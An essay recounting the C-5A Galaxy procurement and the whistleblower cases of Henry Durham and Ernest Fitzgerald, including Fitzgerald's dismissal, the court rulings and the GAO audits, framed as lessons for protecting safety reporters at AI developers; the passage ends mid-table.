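# Henry Durham, Ernest Fitzgerald and the C-5: what two whistleblower cases show about protecting engineers who report safety concerns at AI developers

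## The C-5 program and its two best-known internal critics

Between 1968 and 1971, Henry Durham and Ernest Fitzgerald told Congress that the program to build the C-5A Galaxy, a very large military transport plane, was in worse shape than its builder and buyer admitted. Durham was a production manager at Lockheed Aircraft Corporation, which built the plane, and Fitzgerald was a civilian cost expert at the US Air Force, which ordered it. Both men lost their positions. Government auditors later confirmed much, but not all, of what Durham had said.

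Engineers and researchers at frontier developers, the companies that train the most capable general AI models, sometimes conclude that their employer is taking a dangerous risk or misdescribing one, and some of them report it. To see which steps of the C-5 cases recur in these newer cases, we can compare the route each complaint took, how the employer responded, how the facts were checked and what remedy was open to the person who complained.

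Durham and Fitzgerald were both whistleblowers, meaning current or former insiders who report wrongdoing or danger to someone able to act on it, inside or outside the organization. Durham was therefore already a whistleblower when he complained to his own managers, well before he testified. A reporting channel is the person or body to whom an insider takes a concern, such as a manager, a board, a regulator, a legislature or the press. Retaliation is harm a worker suffers for reporting something, including demotions, transfers and threats as well as dismissal. A protected disclosure is a report that a particular law protects. Each law limits which subjects it covers, who may report and who may receive the report, so a worker can tell the truth about a real danger and still have no protection.

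### The aircraft and the contract

In the early 1960s the Air Force's best jet transport, the Lockheed C-141, could not carry medium tanks or bridging equipment. The C-5A was meant to carry them, with a hold about four times as large. It was 246 feet long and its tail stood six stories high, as Farbo notes in *Congress Begins Hearings on Overspending for the C-5 A Galaxy* (2023).

Boeing, Douglas and Lockheed competed to build the C-5. *Adapting to Flexible Response, 1960-1968* (Poole, 2013), the Pentagon's official history of weapons buying in those years, describes the selection. In August 1965 a selection board of four generals recommended Boeing. The board thought Boeing's design was more sophisticated and found that Lockheed's plane could not take off and land within the required distances. But Boeing had bid $330 million more than Lockheed, and the Secretary of the Air Force, Eugene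 Zuckert, asked all three firms to revise their proposals. Lockheed enlarged its plane's wing, which added 28,000 pounds to the gross weight, and its bid remained the lowest. A large majority of the senior officers and officials who reviewed the new designs voted for Lockheed, and Defense Secretary Robert McNamara announced the award on 30 September 1965.

Accounts agree that Lockheed bid lowest but differ on the margin. Farbo gives rounded bids of $2.3 billion for Boeing, $2.0 billion for Douglas and $1.9 billion for Lockheed. TIME's *The High Cost of Competition*, published just after the award, put the next-lowest bid $250 million above Lockheed's.

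The form of the contract made the price matter more than usual. The services normally held a competition only for development, about a fifth of the total cost, and then bought the production aircraft from the winner, which by then had no rival. Robert Charles, an assistant secretary of the Air Force, had seen this system from the seller's side during 18 years at McDonnell Aircraft. Companies bid low on development, promised too much and made their money back on production. Charles called this "buying icebergs on the installment plan." His alternative was total package procurement, in which a single contract, signed before full development began, set one price for design, testing, production, spare parts and ground equipment. The C-5A was the first aircraft the Air Force bought this way.

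The target price was $1.945 billion for 115 aircraft: five for testing, 53 in a first production run (run A) and 57 in an optional second run (run B). The government would pay 85 percent of any overrun and Lockheed 15 percent, up to a ceiling of 130 percent of the target. Lockheed would, in principle, pay everything above the ceiling. The company also had to correct design faults at its own expense and pay $12,000 a day for each of the first 16 planes that was late. Charles vowed to take Lockheed to court for any breach.

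A repricing formula undercut all this. Air Force lawyers wrote it because industry had wanted a safeguard against ruinous losses. If the test aircraft and run A together cost more than the ceiling, the price of run B would rise by one and a half times the excess percentage. An excess of 6 percent would raise the price of every run B aircraft by 9 percent. Once costs reached 140.5 percent of the target, the multiplier became two. Poole points out that the formula could reward Lockheed for letting the costs of run A climb, since it could then charge more for run B. Costs did pass the 140.5 percent threshold. In September 1968 Lockheed estimated that the first 58 aircraft would cost $1.057 billion more than the target.

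Charles and some of his colleagues blamed special circumstances, with some justification. The Vietnam War and a boom in airline orders had filled suppliers' order books, and inflation exceeded the allowances in the contract. Poole gives more weight to the fixed-price approach itself, arguing that no contractor could estimate the cost of such a complex project as accurately as a fixed price required.

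### Why it paid to look on schedule

Concurrency means building production aircraft while engineers are still developing and testing the design. It saves time if the design holds, but otherwise the builder must rework airframes already on the line. The Air Force had learned this in the 1950s with the F-102 interceptor. Convair had tooled up for mass production before it became clear that drag was keeping the plane below the speed of sound, and the redesign forced the company to discard 20,000 of its 30,000 tools. In 1963 analysts at the RAND Corporation, a research institute that advised the Air Force, found that concurrent programs had taken as long to deliver a first squadron as programs that began with prototypes. The Defense Department was not persuaded, replying that some faults show up only in production or in service, regardless of how the prototype performed.

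Lockheed was soon in a similar position. Wind tunnel tests in early 1966 showed too much drag, and the company had to redesign the wing, the nose and other parts. The General Accounting Office (GAO), which audits federal spending for Congress, reported in June 1969 that the redesign had delayed engineering data to the factory, so workers installed items out of sequence and worked overtime to recover the schedule. The government had already committed itself in January 1969 to the 81 aircraft it eventually bought. In July 1969 a wing broke in a ground test at 128 percent of the greatest load that designers expected in service, short of the required 150 percent.

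Progress payments added a financial motive. The government pays these to a contractor during production, before it receives the finished goods. They keep a company solvent through a long job, and the government can generally reduce or suspend them when work falls behind. Lockheed had little room to absorb such a cut, because its expected profit on the C-5A had shrunk from 10 percent to 4.6 percent within a year of signing. On 1 February 1967 the Air Force also sent Lockheed a "cure notice," a formal warning that it could terminate the contract for default unless the company corrected the plane's deficiencies.

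So a manager who reported that an aircraft was behind schedule was reporting a delay that could cost the company daily penalties, cash and perhaps the contract. Moving the plane to the next station on time, with work still to do, cost nothing that week. The terms of the deal suggest a motive for hiding delays, but they do not prove that anyone at Lockheed falsified anything.

The Air Force had its own reasons not to look closely. Under total package procurement, the contractor was supposed to carry full responsibility, and officials feared that if they stepped in, Lockheed could blame the government for the result. The Air Force office at the plant therefore only tracked costs and schedules and measured progress against milestones. Even those figures could be misleading. Farbo writes that when extra costs began to appear in Lockheed's monthly reports in early 1966, the company said its first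 budget had been mistaken and raised it, and the overrun disappeared from the reports. Poole thinks the Air Force might have caught the overruns earlier if it had probed Lockheed's financial reports. As it was, employees on the factory floor and a few cost analysts in the Pentagon were best placed to know the true state of the program.

### What the aircraft cost

Both men testified before a subcommittee of Congress's Joint Economic Committee, usually called the Proxmire subcommittee after its chairman, Senator William Proxmire, a Wisconsin Democrat. In his opening statement on 29 September 1971, Proxmire said the original plan had been 120 aircraft for $3.4 billion, and the Air Force now expected to pay $4.9 billion for 81. The price per plane had risen from $28 million to $60 million.

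Other official figures use different baselines, and they are easy to confuse.

| Figure | Aircraft | Amount |
|---|---|---|
| Air Force estimate, October 1964 (Poole) | 120 | $2.24 billion, plus $570.5 million for engines |
| Contract targets, October 1965 (Poole) | 115 | $1.945 billion, plus $624 million for engines |
| Original plan, as Proxmire gave it in 1971 | 120 | $3.4 billion |
| Expected cost, as Proxmire gave it in 1971 | 81 | $4.9 billion |

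Lockheed's target price left out the engines, which General Electric built under a separate contract, so comparing the final bill with that target alone makes it look two and a half times too high. Proxmire's figures, which show 44 percent more money spent on about a third fewer planes, make a fairer comparison. Even there, part of the increase in unit price comes from the smaller order, because the cost of design and testing was spread over 81 aircraft instead of 120. The overrun of about $2 billion that made headlines in 1968 was a forecast that included spares, ground equipment and all of run B, most of which the Air Force never bought.

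The C-5A was also less exceptional than its reputation suggested. In 1970 the Defense Department told the Senate Armed Services Committee that the combined cost of 27 major weapons programs had grown by $15 billion. Lockheed had let costs rise to protect the C-5A's performance, and the plane could do most of what the Air Force had asked of it. Charles later put its performance at 101 percent of the original requirement, compared with 87 percent for the much-praised C-141.

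### The rescue of 1971

Charles never got his day in court, because the Defense Department and Lockheed restructured the contract in 1971. Lockheed accepted a fixed loss of $200 million, and the government agreed to reimburse the remaining costs of the 81 aircraft. The main promise of total package procurement was that a contractor would pay for its own bad estimate, but Lockheed now had to do so only up to that amount.

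By then Lockheed was also short of money for its L-1011 TriStar airliner, and the Nixon administration asked Congress to guarantee $250 million in loans to the company. The Pentagon's second-ranking official, David Packard, gave the plan lukewarm support before the Senate Banking Committee. TIME reported that he warned against setting a precedent for helping any company in trouble, and that he based the case for an exception on the possible loss of jobs. TIME's *The Lockheed Bailout Battle* describes workers campaigning for the plan, with machinists and scientists buying newspaper advertisements and aerospace workers writing letters and giving speeches to parent-teacher associations.

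The Senate passed the bill by 49 votes to 48 on 2 August 1971, according to the roll call in Voteview's *Key Vote 92nd Congress > Senate > Vote 164*. It became law a week later. U.S. Congress' *Emergency Loan Guarantee Act* (1971) set up a board made up of the Treasury Secretary and the chairmen of the Federal Reserve and the Securities and Exchange Commission to decide on guarantees. The Act was written for major businesses in general, but Lockheed was the only one that ever applied, according to GAO's *Implementation of the Emergency Loan Guarantee Act*. The guarantee ended in October 1977.

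This was an especially bad time to be a critic at Lockheed's plant in Marietta, Georgia, where the company built the C-5A. The Senate had approved the guarantee by a single vote, largely on the argument that it would save jobs. Proxmire opened his hearing on the C-5A seven weeks after the Act became law. A man who told Congress that Lockheed was delivering incomplete aircraft could easily seem to his neighbors like a threat to their wages.

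### Durham and Fitzgerald

Durham worked for Lockheed, a private contractor, and had no official role in protecting public money. His work in production let him compare what Lockheed's records showed as installed with what was actually on the aircraft. He began raising the discrepancies inside the company in 1969, and by the time he testified he had lost his position and resigned. Most staff at AI developers are in roughly the same situation, because they work for a private company and know things about its product that outsiders have trouble seeing.

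Fitzgerald worked for the customer, the Air Force. From 1965 he was deputy for management systems in the office of its assistant secretary for financial management, so finding excess cost was his job. In 1966 he wrote a report on Lockheed's rising overhead. In November 1968 he told the Proxmire subcommittee that a figure of about $2 billion for the overrun was approximately right. About a year later, the Air Force abolished his post. As a civil servant, he had grounds for appeal that Durham lacked.

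Fitzgerald complained mainly about money, and Durham mainly about missing parts, unreliable records and waste in production, with the danger to aircrews a secondary theme. The C-5A did have a grave structural weakness, which resulted from the contract. When the prototype ran about 12,000 pounds overweight, Lockheed's engineers asked for more powerful engines. The Air Force refused because it was determined to enforce the terms as written, so Lockheed saved weight by chemically thinning structural parts of the wings. The wings later cracked. The Air Force had to restrict the loads its C-5As carried, and between 1980 and 1987 it fitted them with new wings under a $1.5 billion program. This is the part of the C-5 record closest to what worries safety staff at AI developers, a hazard that grows out of commercial pressure, but neither man's complaint centered on it. Their main complaints were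 also easier to verify. An auditor can count missing parts and add up invoices, but has much less to count when checking a warning about what an AI system might do later.

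## Ernest Fitzgerald's testimony, dismissal and reinstatement

Before joining the Air Force in 1965, Fitzgerald served in the Navy, earned a degree in industrial engineering at the University of Alabama and worked for several years as an engineer and manager, according to the Independent Institute's *A. Ernest Fitzgerald*. Industrial engineers study how much labor and material a job should take, so Fitzgerald was inclined to ask whether Lockheed's budget made sense, where an accountant might have asked only whether spending matched it. His question was more useful on the C-5A because Lockheed kept changing the budget.

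Fitzgerald first noticed the trouble in the overhead, the indirect cost of running a plant, which a contractor spreads across everything it makes there. According to Farbo, the steep increases Fitzgerald described in his early 1966 report continued for three years, regardless of what Lockheed's revised budget showed. By the time a senator asked him about the C-5A in public, he had been following its costs for more than two and a half years, and his evidence came from the Air Force's own records.

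The Proxmire subcommittee heard Fitzgerald on 13 November 1968, in the last weeks of Lyndon Johnson's presidency. His superiors did not want him to discuss the C-5's cost overrun. Proxmire already had a figure of about $2 billion, so Fitzgerald could confirm it, avoid the question or mislead Congress. He confirmed it in guarded terms. In *Nixon v. Fitzgerald* (1982), the main judicial account of his case, the U.S. Supreme Court summarized his testimony as saying that the overrun "could approximate" $2 billion. He also disclosed that the C-5 had unexpected technical difficulties.

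Fitzgerald answered a question in open session, from an elected official with the authority to ask it, about a number in the government's files. This was mild for whistleblowing, since he did not leak a document to a reporter or accuse anyone of a crime. Federal law prohibited interfering with a government employee's right to give information to Congress, but the statute had a large gap because it did not expressly let employees sue anyone who violated it.

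### From the testimony to the dismissal

Nobody in the later litigation disputed that the testimony had embarrassed and angered Defense Department officials. They responded over almost fourteen months, mostly in small steps.

The Air Force first took away Fitzgerald's job security. It had earlier notified him that he held career tenure, which makes a civil servant hard to remove. Within two weeks of his testimony, it withdrew the notice and blamed a computer error. The explanation may have been true. His post belonged to the "excepted service," a class of federal jobs outside the rules that protect ordinary competitive appointments, and a personnel system could have misclassified it. But the timing was convenient for the Air Force, and the correction removed protection that Fitzgerald would soon need.

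On 6 January 1969, 54 days after the testimony, John Lang sent the outgoing Secretary of the Air Force, Harold Brown, a memorandum listing three ways to remove Fitzgerald. One was a reduction in force, in which the government abolishes a post, nominally to save money, and so removes the person who holds it. Brown left office without removing Fitzgerald, but his successor, Robert Seamans, eventually did so through a reduction in force.

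The date of Lang's memorandum casts doubt on two popular accounts of Fitzgerald's dismissal. Officials were already studying how to get rid of him before Richard Nixon became President on 20 January and could give orders. They had also identified a reduction in force as a possible method some ten months before the Air Force announced the reorganization that supposedly required one. The memorandum does not prove that Brown asked for the list to punish Fitzgerald for his testimony, but it makes it hard to believe that a neutral search for savings later happened to identify his post.

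Meanwhile, the Air Force took Fitzgerald off the major weapons programs and gave him minor projects, including the costs of a bowling alley in Thailand. Managers can usually reassign staff without giving much of a reason, and an employee who protests looks as if he thinks the work is beneath him. Reassignment also makes a later dismissal easier to justify, because the employer can accurately say that it has little need for a post that now covers only minor projects.

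Air Force officials also accused Fitzgerald of passing confidential material to members of Congress. Such an accusation can damage a Pentagon career even if no one proves it, but the Air Force did not give it as the reason for removing him. To dismiss a protected employee for misconduct or poor work, an agency had to take a civil service "adverse action" and state reasons that the employee could answer. A reduction in force required no accusation, so officials could let the story about confidential papers circulate without having to defend it.

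### The hearing of November 1969

The Air Force announced on 4 November 1969 that it would abolish Fitzgerald's post on 5 January 1970. The Proxmire subcommittee held public hearings on the dismissal between those dates.

The Air Force said it was reorganizing to promote economy and efficiency. By this account, it had decided to abolish a post that Fitzgerald happened to hold. Fitzgerald saw the abolition as the last in a series of penalties that had begun within days of his testimony and included the lost tenure, the trivial assignments and the charge about confidential papers.

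The Air Force's case had some plausibility. Large departments do reorganize under a new administration, and almost a year had passed since the testimony, which is a long time to wait for revenge. By November 1969 Fitzgerald probably did have little work that the Air Force would miss, but that was because the Air Force had taken his work away. Given the state of the C-5A, an Air Force that really wanted to save money also had an obvious reason to keep the official who had been warning about the plane's costs since 1966.

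About 60 members of Congress signed a letter to the President protesting the dismissal as a "punitive action," but the Air Force went ahead with it. Proxmire could summon witnesses and embarrass the department in front of the press, but his subcommittee had no power to reinstate Fitzgerald.

### What the White House did

The dismissal had become a political nuisance by December. Patrick Buchanan, an aide to Nixon, wrote a memorandum on 5 December to prepare him for a news conference. It said that the Air Force was firing "a good public servant" and suggested that Nixon order the Defense Department to keep Fitzgerald. A reporter raised the case on 8 December, and Nixon promised to look into it. Nixon then asked his chief of staff, H. R. Haldeman, to find Fitzgerald another job in the administration. He also seems to have suggested to Robert Mayo, the director of the Bureau of the Budget, that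 Fitzgerald could work there.

Mayo and his deputy, James Schlesinger, resisted. They said they had no senior posts free, and they suspected that Fitzgerald lacked loyalty to the administration's policies and talked too freely to friends in Congress. The Defense Department also opposed the idea. Years later, at oral argument before the U.S. Supreme Court, a lawyer described the department as "violently opposed."

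The plan to re-employ Fitzgerald ended on 20 January 1970, two weeks after his last day. That day Alexander Butterfield, Haldeman's deputy, wrote to Haldeman that Fitzgerald was no doubt a first-rate cost expert but deserved very low marks for loyalty, and that "loyalty is the name of the game." He recommended that they "let him bleed, for a while at least." The U.S. Supreme Court found no evidence that the White House tried to re-employ Fitzgerald after that.

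Butterfield wrote his memorandum after the Air Force had already removed Fitzgerald, so although it is strong evidence of why the administration did not offer Fitzgerald another job, it is much weaker evidence of who was responsible for his dismissal. Butterfield denied any part in the dismissal. The U.S. Supreme Court recorded his account in *Harlow v. Fitzgerald* (1982), the companion case about White House aides. He said that he had no role in any decision about Fitzgerald until Haldeman sought his advice in December 1969, more than a month after the Air Force's announcement, and that he never gave his views to anyone at the Defense Department.

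But an earlier document supported Fitzgerald's side. In May 1969, Butterfield had circulated a memorandum reporting that Fitzgerald planned to "blow the whistle" on shoddy purchasing practices. The memorandum shows that someone in the White House was paying attention to Fitzgerald six months before the Air Force abolished his post, but it doesn't establish whether the White House ordered his dismissal or whether Butterfield did anything more about the matter.

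### Nixon's confession and its retraction

Fitzgerald complained to the Civil Service Commission, the agency that then oversaw federal employment, on the day Butterfield wrote his memorandum. He alleged that the Air Force had removed him in retaliation for truthful testimony. The Commission opened a closed hearing on 4 May 1971. Fitzgerald sued to have the evidence heard in public and won an injunction in 1972. The public hearing began on 26 January 1973.

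The open hearing came another year and eight months after the closed one. Fitzgerald had lost his job and could reasonably have taken the quicker route, but Seamans's testimony made the wait worthwhile. Seamans denied that Fitzgerald had lost his post for testifying, but said that he had received "some advice" from the White House before the Air Force abolished it. When asked for details, he invoked executive privilege, the claim that the President's confidential communications are exempt from disclosure.

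Reporters asked Nixon about the dismissal at a news conference on 31 January 1973. He said he had been "totally aware" that Fitzgerald would lose his job and had approved it. He added that no subordinate had made the decision. It had been submitted to him, he said, and "I made it, and I stick by it."

The next day the White House press office withdrew Nixon's statement. The spokesman said that Nixon had confused Fitzgerald with another former employee, and that nobody had ever brought him the decision about Fitzgerald.

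White House recordings of Nixon's conversations complicate both versions. A few hours after the news conference, he privately told an aide, Charles Colson, that he had ordered the firing. He then claimed responsibility again to another aide, John Ehrlichman, who corrected him on several details, and Nixon concluded that he had been "thinking of another case." The retraction followed that conversation.

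The tapes don't settle whether what Nixon told the reporters was true. He had no audience to impress when he talked to Colson, so he evidently believed it, at least that afternoon. But he was recalling one personnel matter among many, more than three years later, and he gave way when someone who remembered the details challenged him. A less charitable reader could doubt that he had misremembered, because by then the admission was causing legal and political trouble and Ehrlichman had a reason to talk him out of it.

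Nixon's behavior in 1969 fits the retraction better than the confession. Buchanan, writing to him in December, treated the dismissal as an Air Force blunder, and Nixon looked for another job for Fitzgerald. Both would be odd, the second more so, if Nixon had personally ordered the dismissal that autumn. The surviving evidence does not rule out that he approved it without much thought and regretted the publicity.

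Fitzgerald's lawyers relied on a series of conversations between Seamans and Bryce Harlow, the Nixon aide who handled relations with Congress, which might be the source of the "advice." Harlow answered that Seamans had told him efficiency required the reduction in force. If so, the Air Force was informing the White House of a decision rather than receiving one.

Air & Space Forces Magazine's *What, Ernie, Going So Soon?*, a short notice of Fitzgerald's retirement, states as fact that Nixon ordered him fired, which the evidence does not show. It is well established that Air Force staff considered a reduction in force in January 1969 and that Seamans had some contact with the White House before carrying one out. Whether anyone there told him to do it remains unknown.

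### The Civil Service Commission's decision

On 18 September 1973, after more than 4,000 pages of testimony, the Commission's chief examiner ruled in Fitzgerald's favor, but on a narrower ground than the one Fitzgerald had argued.

The examiner found that the Air Force had broken civil service regulations. It had presented the reorganization as an economy measure but had acted for "reasons purely personal to" Fitzgerald. An agency may use a reduction in force to eliminate a post it does not need, but not to remove a particular person, because that would let it avoid following the adverse action procedure and justifying the dismissal. The examiner recommended that the Air Force give Fitzgerald his old position or one of comparable authority, and the Commission ordered back pay.

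The examiner found, however, that the evidence did not support the allegation that the Air Force had abolished the post and removed Fitzgerald in retaliation for revealing the overrun to the Proxmire subcommittee on 13 November 1968. The personal reasons were Fitzgerald's superiors' dissatisfaction with his performance, and the examiner cited remarks that Fitzgerald was not a "team player" and was "not on the Air Force team." The examiner did not decide whether such dissatisfaction would have justified dismissing Fitzgerald through the proper procedure.

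The Commission did not uphold Fitzgerald's dismissal, but it found that the evidence fell short of proving that his testimony had played a part in it. It therefore did not find that he was a victim of retaliation for testifying, though it did not rule this out.

The two findings are hard to separate. Fitzgerald's superiors complained that he was not on the team, and he had recently confirmed a $2 billion overrun to a hostile senator, so his testimony is an obvious candidate for what they had in mind. The examiner himself thought it evident that top Air Force officials regarded Fitzgerald as Proxmire's man, even if they never quite said so. He noted that Fitzgerald had become a consultant to Proxmire's committee after leaving the Air Force, and that Proxmire had appeared at the hearing as a character witness.

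The examiner had some reason to be cautious, though. Fitzgerald had been reporting unwelcome costs since 1966, and doing that job properly could have made him enemies on its own. If his superiors already wanted him gone, his testimony to Congress may have been only their latest grievance. Fitzgerald had to persuade the examiner that the testimony explained his dismissal, which is hard to do when motives are mixed.

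He could win without proving it only because federal regulations restricted how an agency could abolish a post. Even then, an equally truthful analyst who was not a veteran might have had no case. Fitzgerald's job was in the excepted service, which the ordinary protections did not cover. A federal appeals court had held in 1972 that he was still entitled to the reduction-in-force procedures, because he was a Navy veteran and Congress had given veterans special protection in federal employment.

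### Getting the job back

Fitzgerald returned to the Air Force in 1974 in a lower-level post than his old one, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine. The examiner had allowed for a job with "comparable authority," and the Defense Department and Fitzgerald disagreed about whether the new job had it.

So Fitzgerald went back to court to enforce an order he had already won. The Air Force settled the case on 15 June 1982, agreeing to make him Management Systems Deputy to the assistant secretary again from 21 June. He had waited three years and eight months for a ruling on his dismissal, and it took almost nine more years to get the Air Force to carry out what he understood the ruling to mean.

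### The suit for damages

Reinstatement and back pay do not compensate anyone for a damaged reputation, and they do not penalize the responsible officials personally. After the Commission's decision, Fitzgerald therefore sued eight Defense Department officials, Butterfield and some unnamed White House aides. He alleged a continuing conspiracy to take away his job, keep him from getting another and damage his reputation.

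The District of Columbia allowed three years for such a suit, and Fitzgerald had lost his post in January 1970. A federal judge dismissed the case as too late in 1974. In 1977 the appeals court revived it, but only against Butterfield, reasoning that Fitzgerald had no grounds to suspect the White House until 1973, when the "let him bleed" memorandum became public. He had known about the Pentagon's part from the start, so the officials closest to the decision were out of the case. Fitzgerald had spent those three years pursuing his complaint at the Commission, and by doing that first he lost much of his chance to sue.

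The revived suit let Fitzgerald's lawyers question witnesses under oath and obtain documents, and in July 1978 he added Nixon and Harlow as defendants. His complaint quoted Nixon's words from the 1973 news conference. In March 1980 the trial judge ruled that the case against Nixon, Harlow and Butterfield should go to trial. The judge inferred a right to sue from the statute protecting communication with Congress and from a criminal law against obstructing congressional testimony, although neither expressly created one. The U.S. Supreme Court never decided whether that inference was correct.

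Nixon appealed on the ground that a President cannot be sued for his official acts. While his petition to the Supreme Court was pending, he paid Fitzgerald $142,000, and the two agreed that he would pay another $28,000 only if the Court rejected his claim to absolute immunity. The justices held that the possible $28,000 payment left a real dispute for them to decide.

### The two rulings on immunity

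The Supreme Court decided both cases on 24 June 1982, three days after Fitzgerald's restoration took effect.

Most executive officials already had qualified immunity, which protected them from damages only if they had acted in good faith. Judges and prosecutors had absolute immunity, which protected them even if a plaintiff proved malice. The Court voted five to four to give the President absolute immunity as well. Justice Lewis Powell wrote that a President has to make decisions that arouse intense feelings, that his visibility makes him an easy target, and that private lawsuits would distract him from duties the whole country depends on.

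The immunity covers everything within the "outer perimeter" of a President's official responsibility. Fitzgerald argued that his dismissal fell outside it because Congress had protected his job by law and no President had authority to override that protection. Powell replied that on this reasoning a President would face trial whenever someone alleged that he had acted unlawfully, and the immunity would be worthless. Powell concluded that the dismissal fell within the perimeter because a President has authority over how the Secretary runs the Air Force, including reorganizations and reductions in force. The Commission had ruled for Fitzgerald because the reduction in force was a pretext. But to find out whether Nixon shared in the pretext, a court would have had to examine his motives, which Powell considered too intrusive.

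Justice Byron White argued in dissent that immunity should depend on the function a President was performing, and that attaching it to the office placed the President above the law. Powell answered that impeachment, the press, congressional oversight and a President's concern for his reputation would still restrain misconduct. These checks may well deter a President, but none of them compensates the person he has harmed.

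In Harlow and Butterfield's case, the U.S. Supreme Court refused to extend the President's absolute immunity to his aides and gave them qualified immunity instead. It also changed the test for qualified immunity, so that officials would lose the defense only if they violated a clearly established right that a reasonable person would have known about. Plaintiffs could no longer defeat the defense simply by alleging malice, which made many weak suits easier to dismiss before trial. The new test applied to government officials generally, so a case that began with the C-5A also shaped lawsuits unrelated to whistleblowers.

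Neither decision settled who had removed Fitzgerald. Powell assumed for the sake of argument that Nixon had ordered the reorganization. The time limit barred the claims against the Pentagon officials, and Nixon was immune because he had been president, so none of them had to defend the dismissal at a trial for damages.

### The cost of winning

Thirteen years and seven months passed between Fitzgerald's testimony and his restoration. He spent about four of those years outside the Air Force and another eight in a post he considered inferior to the one he had lost. The $142,000 Nixon paid him comes to about $11,400 a year, before any legal costs, for the twelve and a half years between his dismissal and restoration.

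The delay in reinstating Fitzgerald served anyone who wanted him kept away from the major weapons programs. By the time he got his old title back, C-5A production had long since ended, and Nixon, Seamans and Brown had all left government. Fitzgerald also had advantages that few dismissed employees have, including a senator who held hearings for him, steady press coverage and a President who admitted responsibility on the record.

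### Fitzgerald's later career

He stayed at the Pentagon and kept challenging it. In the 1980s he helped publicize the prices the Air Force paid for spare parts. In 1987 he refused to sign a new secrecy agreement that covered "classifiable" as well as classified information. He objected that an official could tell Congress something harmless and then discover that someone had decided it should have been secret. Congress restricted the use of such agreements in a spending law at the end of that year.

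Fitzgerald also wrote two books about military spending, *The High Priests of Waste* (1972) and *The Pentagonists* (1989). He retired in March 2006 at age 79, after 42 years in government service by Air & Space Forces Magazine's count. He died in 2019.

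## What government auditors confirmed of Durham's charges

Fitzgerald had confirmed a number that was already in the government's files, but Durham described conditions inside the factory of a private company, Lockheed, which disputed his account. The Proxmire subcommittee needed someone who could go into the plant and read the company's records, so it relied on Congress's own auditors at the GAO.

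GAO was already auditing Lockheed's C-5 spending when Durham testified to the subcommittee in September 1971. In June 1971 the Air Force began paying Lockheed for the plane from a special bank account, and federal law required GAO to audit the payments every quarter and report to Congress within 30 days. GAO issued its first report on 9 August 1971, seven weeks before Durham's testimony. By the end of March 1972, Lockheed had received $320 million from the account.

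The quarterly audits sorted this money into broad categories, such as $19.7 million for labor and $27.9 million for overhead in the first three months of 1972. Auditors could not tell from such totals whether a particular aircraft had moved down the line with parts missing. To check that, they needed to know which records to pull, and Durham had given the subcommittee documents from the plant as exhibits.

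The GAO also had access to much more than invoices. For a later inquiry into Durham's charges, it read Lockheed's internal audit reports and manufacturing procedures, interviewed its managers and engineers, and watched employees test metal parts (GAO, 1973). Anyone checking a safety warning from inside an AI developer would need similar access.

### The staff study of March 1972

The GAO's regional office in Atlanta checked Durham's charges and gave a separate verdict on each of his exhibits. Comptroller General Elmer Staats, who headed the GAO, testified to the subcommittee about the results in March 1972.

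| Durham's charge | Finding of the GAO staff | Amounts |
|---|---|---|
| Lockheed received excess progress payments | Correct | About $400 million, after which the Air Force made a further $705 million available |
| Aircraft had missing parts | Durham's missing-parts report was valid | – |
| Titanium fasteners ran over budget | Overrun, but smaller than Durham's figure | Durham: $30 million. Lockheed projections: $25 million and $21.3 million. GAO estimate: $10.4 million |
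| Purchasing at Chattanooga was wasteful | Substantially accurate | – |
| Lockheed mishandled part kits | Partly substantiated | – |
| Lockheed bought the same items twice | Deferred for further audit | – |

The GAO accepted Durham's report of missing parts. This finding mattered most to his credibility because his whole complaint had grown out of comparing records with aircraft. If the GAO had found the report unreliable, Lockheed could have dismissed his other charges by saying he had misread his own paperwork.

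The GAO had reported in 1969 that late engineering data forced workers to install items out of sequence, so some parts would have been missing even on an honestly run line. Durham's more serious allegation was that Lockheed's records hid the gaps. A valid list of missing parts could not prove deliberate deception by itself, because an investigator would also have to show who made a false entry and what that person knew.

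The fastener charge is the clearest example of Durham finding a real problem but apparently overestimating its size. Titanium fasteners are the light, strong and expensive bolts and pins that hold an airframe together. Durham put the overrun on them at $30 million, nearly three times the GAO's estimate of $10.4 million.

Durham's figure of $30 million was much closer to Lockheed's own projections of $25 million and $21.3 million. It was a fifth higher than the first and about two-fifths higher than the second. Both projections were more than double the GAO's estimate, so a critic who relied on what people inside the company expected to lose would have arrived at a number well above the GAO's without inventing anything. Still, someone who remembered only the $30 million would have overestimated the waste.

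The GAO staff also learned that Air Force officials at the plant had not investigated Durham's fastener charges. This reflects worse on the program's oversight than the dispute over the amount does. Even $10.4 million was worth an inquiry, and these officials were the government's permanent representatives at Marietta. Their inaction fits the hands-off approach of total package procurement.

The GAO staff found Durham's charge about purchasing at Lockheed's operation in Chattanooga, Tennessee, substantially accurate. They upheld only part of his charge about kits, the sets of parts a factory gathers in advance for a particular assembly job. They reached no verdict on his charge of duplicate procurement and left it for further audit.

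### How Lockheed came to be overpaid

The staff judged the $400 million figure, by far the largest sum in the study, to be "correct." It came from the Defense Contract Audit Agency, the Pentagon's own auditor of contractors, which reported in February 1970 that the government had overpaid Lockheed by about $400 million as of 20 January. Proxmire's subcommittee asked the GAO about the overpayment at its March 1972 hearings, and in a later letter the GAO attributed it to a choice of accounting method.

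The C-5 contract originally capped progress payments at 90 percent of the costs incurred on items Lockheed had not yet delivered. To find those costs, Lockheed took everything it had spent so far and subtracted the cost of what it had already handed over:

maximum payment = 90% × (total costs incurred − cost of delivered items)

The result depends on what counts as the cost of a delivered item. Defense Department regulations listed three methods in order of preference: the actual cost of each item, a projected cost if the contractor's records were reliable enough, and the contract price. Lockheed used the contract price, the least preferred method.

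This makes no difference when a plane costs what the contract assumed. When it costs more, subtracting only its price leaves the overrun among the costs eligible for progress payments, as if Lockheed had spent the money on planes still in the factory. In a GAO example, delivered items had cost $20 more than their price, which raised the eligible costs from $130 to $150 and the maximum payment from $117 to $135. In effect, the government advanced the contractor 90 percent of its overrun on goods already delivered.

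Both the contract and the regulations permitted this, so the overpayment was neither theft nor a breach. GAO nonetheless judged the method "inappropriate under the circumstances," because progress payments exist to finance undelivered work and both Lockheed and the Air Force were projecting an overrun by June 1968. The Air Force said Lockheed had used the method from the start of the contract, but GAO dated its use from about six months before that projection.

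The Air Force gave several reasons for letting it continue. The contract's ceiling price would have to rise anyway because of inflation and the repricing of run B. Lockheed had taken its disputes to the Armed Services Board of Contract Appeals, which rules on cases between the military and its suppliers, and suddenly changing the payment terms might have given the company a claim for breach of contract. The Air Force also feared that suspending payments or recovering much of the money would stop production and make the program cost more in the end.

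The last reason was probably the strongest, given Lockheed's finances. It also limited what the Air Force could achieve by withholding money, because the Air Force couldn't let Lockheed run out of cash.

After the audit agency's report, the Air Force allowed Lockheed to draw more in payments. GAO broke down the further $705 million as follows.

| Change between February 1970 and May 1971 | Amount (millions) |
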